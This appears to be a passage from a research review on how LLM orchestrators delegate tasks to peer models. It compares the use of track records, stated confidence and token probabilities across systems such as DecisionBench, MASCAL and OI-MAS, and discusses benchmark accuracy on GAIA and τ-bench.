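Random choice among ten peers would find the best one about 10% of the time. Summaries based on company statements and public rankings led to worse choices than names alone. Choices were best when the orchestrator had to look up track records, but with only 122 delegations, the advantage over putting the same records in the prompt could be chance. Final quality barely changed on any of the three tests, and no condition differed reliably from names alone.

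### Why better choices did not raise quality

When orchestrators could request track records, the share of their delegations that went to the best-suited peer doubled, mainly because they delegated less. Among the scored delegations, well-placed ones fell from 48 to 36, while badly placed ones fell from 291 to 86. If the same rates hold for GAIA, orchestrators made about six well-placed delegations per 100 tasks in both conditions. Making fewer bad delegations saved some money, but most tasks that would have gone to a poorly chosen peer stayed with an orchestrator that may have been no better at them.

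Delegation was also too rare to matter much. On τ-bench, orchestrators delegated 89 times in 7,260 runs. On GAIA, if each well-placed delegation raised the chance of finishing the task by 20 percentage points, doubling such delegations from six to twelve per 100 tasks would raise accuracy by 1.2 points. Judging by the reported significance levels, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a change smaller than about 1.6 points.

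The label "best-suited" is uncertain. The profile of Claude Opus 4.7 gives an 82% success rate at following a company's policies, but that is 9 successes in 11 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 95%. The top-ranked model may be there by luck, so an orchestrator that agrees with the ranking more often does not necessarily choose better. Gao and colleagues add that the two models that wrote summaries agreed only moderately about their subjects' strengths (correlation 0.54).

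Some orchestrators also chose certain models disproportionately often. GPT-5.5 delegated to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected from their share of the pool, though that figure is based on 52 delegations.

The researchers estimate the accuracy of perfect delegation by supposing that the orchestrator had given each whole task to the peer with the best record on the task's main skill. Accuracy would have been 67.5% on GAIA instead of 40.7%, 84.8% on τ-bench instead of 69.5%, and 84.9% on function calls instead of 53.6%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the chosen peer would do as well on these tasks as it did on earlier ones, and that the top peer in a noisy ranking is really the best.

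Weak orchestrators have most of that room for improvement. MiniMax-M2.5 got 17% on GAIA and could have reached 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 93%, had almost nothing to gain. A designer could get much of that improvement by giving the whole job to a stronger model, with no delegation. Weak orchestrators lost points mainly by keeping work they should have handed over, and they can't learn which tasks those are from a profile of their peers. Gemini 3 Flash did improve on GAIA, from 40.6% to 57.1%, when it could look up track records, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse with every kind of information.

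### What each comparison held fixed

Not all of these systems test self-knowledge. DecisionBench and CADMAS-CTX mainly test track records, so their results are relevant to whether a router is worth using. The others use signals from the delegates, but most also change something else.

| System | Source of the estimate | Same in both arms of the comparison | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
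| MASCAL, confidence hidden (Fan and colleagues) | Delegate's trained confidence | Models, training, search budget | Second agent missing an input it expects |
| Llama cascade (Hao and colleagues) | Token probabilities | Both models, number of expensive calls | Little, but a count of past results might do as well |
| Marking cascades (Burleigh) | Stated confidence | Cases and prompt | Accuracy, fallback and price |
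| OI-MAS (Wang and colleagues) | Token probabilities, in training only | Pool of models | A weaker penalty for expense |
| MetaCogAgent (Wang and Shu) | Stated confidence and track record | Underlying model | Unclear, because the figures conflict |
| CADMAS-CTX (Qiao) | Track record, with a self-reported start | Agents | Separate records, with almost no part for self-knowledge |
| DecisionBench (Gao and colleagues) | Track record | Models and tasks | No gain in quality to explain |

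MASCAL and the Llama cascade show that using confidence can improve the results of a given set of models. Neither compares two delegates, so they don't show that an orchestrator should give up accuracy to get better confidence. MarketBench's comparison of a market with a single router didn't settle this question either.

A direct test would compare two delegates on the same tasks, with the same prices and fallback, where one is more accurate and the other is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers ran this test with people watching coloured dots. None of these systems has been tested this way with agents on long jobs.
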